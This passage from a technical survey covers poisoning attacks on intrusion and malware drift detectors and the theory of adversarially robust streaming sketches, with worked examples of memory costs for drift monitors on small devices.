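Kloft and Laskov's bounds apply to an average, in which a single observation has little influence. A neural network can learn a special response to a rare pattern without changing its behaviour on other inputs. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) implanted such responses in intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, and the detectors still worked almost normally on clean inputs. The smallest share in the web experiments was 5,500 times larger. The two figures come from different tasks, and the detectors in the 2026 study learned from labelled examples. Even so, the limit of ν/(1 − ν) is not a safe assumption for a baseline learned by a neural network.

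Spelter and colleagues detect the tampering by comparing the suspect network with a distilled baseline model, which is trained to imitate the network's behaviour. They then clean the training data or remove the neurons responsible. To run this comparison locally, a device would need room for a second model.

Adding more hostile training samples can make an attack less successful. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found this when drift detectors used an autoencoder. Their paper, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, examined two detectors that select drifting software samples for a human analyst. They counted an attack as successful only if the malware classifier judged a sample harmless and the drift detector did not send it to the analyst.

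Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limited room around the centre of the harmless class. The autoencoder has to keep the hostile samples distinguishable to rebuild them, so it places some of them further out, where the drift detector is more likely to flag them. This protection is an unintended side effect of the architecture and is not guaranteed. The researchers also retrained the models from scratch on stored samples, which a one-pass detector cannot do.

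Few studies have tested poisoning on data streams so far. *Online AutoML* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom studied it in systems that automatically choose and update their models as data arrive.

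## Random summaries facing inputs chosen in response to alarms

Poisoning changes what a detector has learned. If a detector relies on random numbers, its alarms can also reveal something about those numbers. When a person or machine reacts to the alarms, later data may depend on the random numbers, in which case the usual proofs of accuracy no longer apply. Computer scientists call such a source of data an adaptive adversary, even if no one intends harm.

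### Running sums with random signs

Suppose an engineer sorts the apple images into groups and compares the counts with those of a reference sample of the same size. With four groups, the differences might be *x* = (3, −1, 0, −2), which means three more images than in the reference sample for group 1, one fewer for group 2 and two fewer for group 4. The squared length of *x*, 9 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 14, summarizes the change in one number.

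*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a classic way to estimate this number without storing the counts. The device gives each group a random sign, +1 or −1, and keeps a running sum. Each new image adds its group's sign to the sum, and each reference image subtracts it. The square of the sum estimates the squared length. A single estimate is very rough, so the device keeps several sums, each with its own random signs, and averages their squares.

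| Signs of groups 1 to 4 | Running sum | Square |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 3 − 1 + 0 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| + − + + | 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2 | 4 |
| + + − − | 3 − 1 − 0 + 2 = 4 | 16 |
| + − + − | 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 36 |

The squares average 14. The result is exact because these four rows cover every combination of signs for the three groups that changed, apart from reversing all the signs at once. With randomly drawn signs, 200 sums give a typical error of about 10%.

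This is a linear sketch, because every stored number is a weighted sum of the counts with fixed weights. The sketch stores 200 sums of four bytes each, which take up 800 bytes however many groups there are. The device can recompute the signs from a 16-byte seed for each sum, which brings the total to 4 kB. Exact counters would take up 4 MB for a million groups but only 4 kB for 1,000 groups, where the sketch saves no memory.

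### Where the proof needs independence

Let *s*_i be the sign of group *i*. The square of a running sum is

(Σ *s*_i *x*_i)² = Σ *x*_i² + Σ_{i≠j} *s*_i *s*_j *x*_i *x*_j.

The first part is the squared length. If the signs don't depend on *x*, each product *s*_i *s*_j is +1 as often as −1, so the second part averages zero, but it may not if *x* depends on the signs. In the last row of the table, the signs match the directions of the changes, and the estimate is 36 instead of 14. If 1,000 groups each changed by 1 in the direction of their signs, the estimate would be 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

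For a drift monitor, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Suppose the device stores only the first and third sums in the table. If 100 images move from group 2 to group 1, both sums stay at zero. Every linear sketch with fewer sums than groups misses some changes in this way. Random signs make it unlikely that a given change is one of them, but only if the change doesn't depend on the signs.

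Published outputs can create this dependence. If a single running sum starts at zero and receives one image from each of two groups, the estimate is 4 when the groups' signs agree and 0 when they differ. Anyone who sees the estimate therefore learns whether the signs agree. With 200 sums, each output reveals less about any one sign, but the information accumulates across outputs. Even an alarm, which shows only whether the estimate is above a threshold, reveals some information about the signs.

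Inputs can come to depend on a sketch's earlier outputs by accident. A technician might try 100 lamp settings and keep the one with the lowest reading. If all the settings are equally far from normal and the sketch's errors on them are unrelated, the lowest reading will be almost a quarter too low. The camera then runs permanently on the setting whose distance from normal the sketch underestimates most. Woodruff and Zhou give the example of an internet provider that reroutes traffic whenever its sketch flags something suspicious, which changes the traffic it processes next.

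### Hardt and Woodruff's theorem

Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that this weakness affects all linear sketches that estimate length. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The sketch draws its weights once, at the start, and then keeps them.
- The adversary sees the sketch's answers and may choose each input in response to earlier ones.
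- The number of inputs may grow as a polynomial in the size of the sketch.
- The inputs may be any real numbers, positive or negative.

Under these conditions, no linear sketch can estimate the length to within any fixed factor. The adversary can always find a set of inputs on which the sketch is wrong with constant probability. This holds even if the sketch has almost as many sums as groups and unlimited time to compute its answer.

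Real data streams consist of whole-number counts, which the original proof doesn't cover. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to sketches with integer weights and integer inputs, so it applies to streams in which items can be added and removed.

A later paper, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives a more precise number of answers. It reports that an adversary can defeat any linear sketch with *r* sums and a permitted relative error of ε after about *r* + ε²*r*² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 200 sums and an error of 10%, that is about 600 answers, or ten minutes at one per second. For 10,000 sums at the same error, it is about a million. The paper also describes a sketch of about 1/ε² sums that withstands roughly 1/ε² adaptive inputs, so the limit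 is tight for sketches of that size.

How a device computes its answers from the sums also matters. CountSketch is a linear sketch that finds unusually frequent items. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues showed in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) that its usual estimator can fail after about as many inputs as the sketch has numbers. A slightly modified sketch with a different estimator withstands about the square of that many inputs.

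### Fresh copies for streams that only grow

One defence is to stop using random signs once an output has revealed something about them. In *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) call this sketch switching. The device runs many sketches with independent signs on the same stream but publishes estimates from only one at a time. It repeats the last published estimate until the active sketch's current estimate differs from it by more than the permitted error. It then publishes the current estimate and switches to a sketch whose signs have not yet influenced any output.

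The number of sketches needed depends on how many times the true value can change noticeably. If items are only added, the squared length of the vector of counts never falls. After a billion items it is at most 10¹⁸, so it can grow by 10% only about 435 times. The sums of 435 sketches would take up 348 kB, more memory than the Raspberry Pi Pico has. For counting distinct items, an optimised version multiplies the memory needed by only about (1/ε) ln(1/ε), or 23 at an error of 10%.

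Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also describe a method that needs only one sketch. If the published number rarely changes, it can follow relatively few sequences, and the adversary can produce only one stream for each. The engineer makes the sketch accurate enough that it is unlikely to fail on any of these streams. Later methods estimate only the change since the last accurate value. Woodruff and Zhou report that for streams that only grow, these methods need little more memory than an unprotected sketch.

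Drift monitors often can't use this advantage because the difference between current and reference counts can rise and fall, growing when steam covers the lens and shrinking when the steam clears. In the worst case, the difference changes noticeably with every image, and sketch switching would need a billion copies for a billion images.

### Hiding the signs with noise

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to published statistics that they barely depend on any one person's record. In *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) apply this method by treating the random signs of each sketch as a private record, so the published answer reveals very little about any single sketch.

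This reduces the number of copies to about the square root of the number of noticeable changes. A billion changes would require about 31,600 copies, compared with a logarithm of about 30 for a stream that doesn't react to the outputs. At 800 bytes each, the copies would use 25 MB, almost 100 times the Pico's memory.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs* (Ben-Eliezer, Eden and Onak, 2021) reduced the memory needed further by treating short and long lists of groups differently. If only a few groups have non-zero counts, the device can store them exactly, without any random signs. If 4,000 groups have non-zero counts, the length is at least √4,000, or about 63. One item changes the length by at most 1, so a substantial change takes dozens of items. A stream of a billion items then allows about 16 million such changes, and the square root of 16 million is also 4,000. In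 general, the memory needed for the squared length of a stream of *m* items is proportional to *m*^0.4.

### New random signs during the stream

*Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) shows that a protected algorithm can handle long streams with additions and removals using memory that grows more slowly than the number of groups, which many researchers had believed impossible. The algorithm draws new random signs during the stream, so Hardt and Woodruff's theorem doesn't apply to it.

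Let *z* be the counts before a new sketch starts and *q* the changes since then. The old sketch covers both, while the new one covers only *q*. The true value is

‖*z* + *q*‖² = ‖*z*‖² + 2⟨*z*, *q*⟩ + ‖*q*‖²,

where ⟨*z*, *q*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The algorithm has three parts:

1. The estimator ignores the middle term and adds ‖*z*‖² and ‖*q*‖². For *z* = (3, 4) and *q* = (4, −3), the middle term is zero, and the estimate of 50 is correct.
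2. The corrector checks the estimate with the old sketch and replaces it if it is wrong. For *q* = (3, 4), the estimate would still be 50, but the true value is 100.
3. The learner uses each mistake to improve a guess *z*′ of the earlier counts, because a mistake means that *q* points partly along *z*. From then on, the estimator adds ‖*z* − *z*′‖² and ‖*z*′ + *q*‖².

Each correction multiplies the guess's squared error by at most 1 − ε². With ε = 10% and a starting value of 10¹⁸, at most about 4,100 corrections can occur, so the old signs influence few outputs. The algorithm also protects the new sketch by applying the same steps to shorter parts of the stream.

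The table shows how memory grows with *m*, leaving out constants and the cost of accuracy.

| Method | Items can be removed | Growth | At *m* = one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sketch, no reaction to outputs | Yes | log *m* | 30 |
| Sketch switching | No | log *m* | 30 |
| Sketch switching | Yes | *m* | 1,000,000,000 |
| Differential privacy | Yes | √*m* | 31,600 |
| Exact list combined with sketches | Yes | *m*^0.4 | 4,000 |
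| Estimator, corrector and learner | Yes | a power of log *m* | 27,000 for the third power, 810,000 for the fourth |

The newest method is the best for extremely long streams, but not necessarily for streams of a billion items. Its theorem includes an unspecified power of the logarithm of the stream length, and at a billion items the fourth power is already larger than the square root of the length.

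Two more papers from 2026 improve the method. In *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend it to the number of distinct items and the entropy of the group counts, both of which could help detect drift. They also estimate the earth mover's distance, which measures how far items would have to move to turn one histogram into another. On a grid with *d* dimensions and Δ steps in each, that estimate can be off by a factor that grows with *d* log Δ. For a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, *d* log₂ Δ is 20, so the estimate may be too rough to reveal a small shift.

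The paper on adaptive data analysis reduced the memory needed to estimate the squared length. That memory grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴, so the factor for a 10% error drops from 10,000 to 100. Woodruff and Zhou note that for statistics that give more weight to the largest counts, such as the sum of their cubes, the best protected algorithms still need memory that grows as a power of *m*.

### Adversaries with limited computing power or memory

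Cryptography can protect the random numbers from an adversary with limited computing power. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues do this for counting distinct items in a stream that only grows. The device applies a function with a secret key to each item, and the results look random to anyone without the key. The protected version needs about as much memory as the best unprotected one. This defence fails if the adversary can read the key from the device's memory, which is a realistic risk for a phone or a stolen camera.

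Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025), in *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, instead consider an adversary that remembers only the latest output, though it can use new random numbers at every step. If the device rounds its outputs to a few values, this adversary can only switch between a few streams that it could have written in advance. An ordinary sketch can handle this with moderately more memory if the statistic doesn't depend on the order of the items.

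Each bit that the adversary can remember doubles the memory bound, so ten bits multiply it by about 1,000 and 30 bits by about a billion. The defence is therefore useless against a person who can write down past alarms, but it suits simple automatic reactions. For example, a conveyor belt that slows down whenever the alarm is on has no memory of earlier alarms.

### How much this matters for drift monitors

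Many of the detectors suitable for small devices use no random numbers. CUSUM, ADWIN, FOCuS, the Keio centroids and Frequent Directions always produce the same result from the same stream. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues note that deterministic algorithms are robust to inputs chosen in response to their outputs, because their guarantees cover every possible input. An attacker can still evade such a detector, for example by keeping every score just below the level at which CUSUM's sum rises. CUSUM then correctly computes a sum of zero and never raises an alarm.

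Exact counting is also deterministic, and practical for a few thousand groups. Sketches are more useful for streams with millions of possible items, such as internet addresses. LODA and xStream also rely on random projections. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem concerns estimates of a vector's length, so it doesn't directly prove that these detectors fail. However, their projections can also miss some changes in the input, and someone who learned the projections could choose inputs that exploit this.

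A monitor that publishes only alarms is much safer than one that publishes its estimates. The adversary sees no output until the first alarm, so a deterministic adversary's inputs up to that point are fixed in advance. A randomised adversary picks one such fixed stream at random. The first alarm is therefore as reliable as it would be without an adversary.

After an alarm, the device can switch to new signs if it has the reference sample's sums for them, which the engineer can compute before deployment. Storing 200 sums for each of a hundred alarms takes 80 kB. Ten alarms among a billion images can occur in about 2²⁷⁷ patterns, so if the device keeps its old signs instead, the argument about possible output sequences implies that the sketch would need roughly nine times as much memory as for a fixed stream.

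These theorems cover the worst case, an adversary who sees every output and, except in the cryptographic version, has unlimited computing power. A grower who learns a day later that the plant rejected a crate has far less information. The bounds therefore can't be used to predict how long an ordinary attacker would need. Measuring that would require attacking a working monitor.

Deterministic detectors can have a related problem if they repeatedly check the same reference data. With Kloft and Laskov's cap on false alarms, for example, the result of each check can affect where the centre moves next, so the sample gradually becomes less representative of the data on which the detector makes its decisions. For *k* such checks with an error of at most α, the best general method previously needed about √*k*/α² reference observations, and Gribelyuk and colleagues reduced this to about √*k*/α +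 1/α². For hourly checks over a year with an error of 1%, the requirement falls from about 936,000 observations to 19,400, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kloft and Laskov used 500, although a detector that shows only an occasional reset reveals much less information than these bounds allow for.
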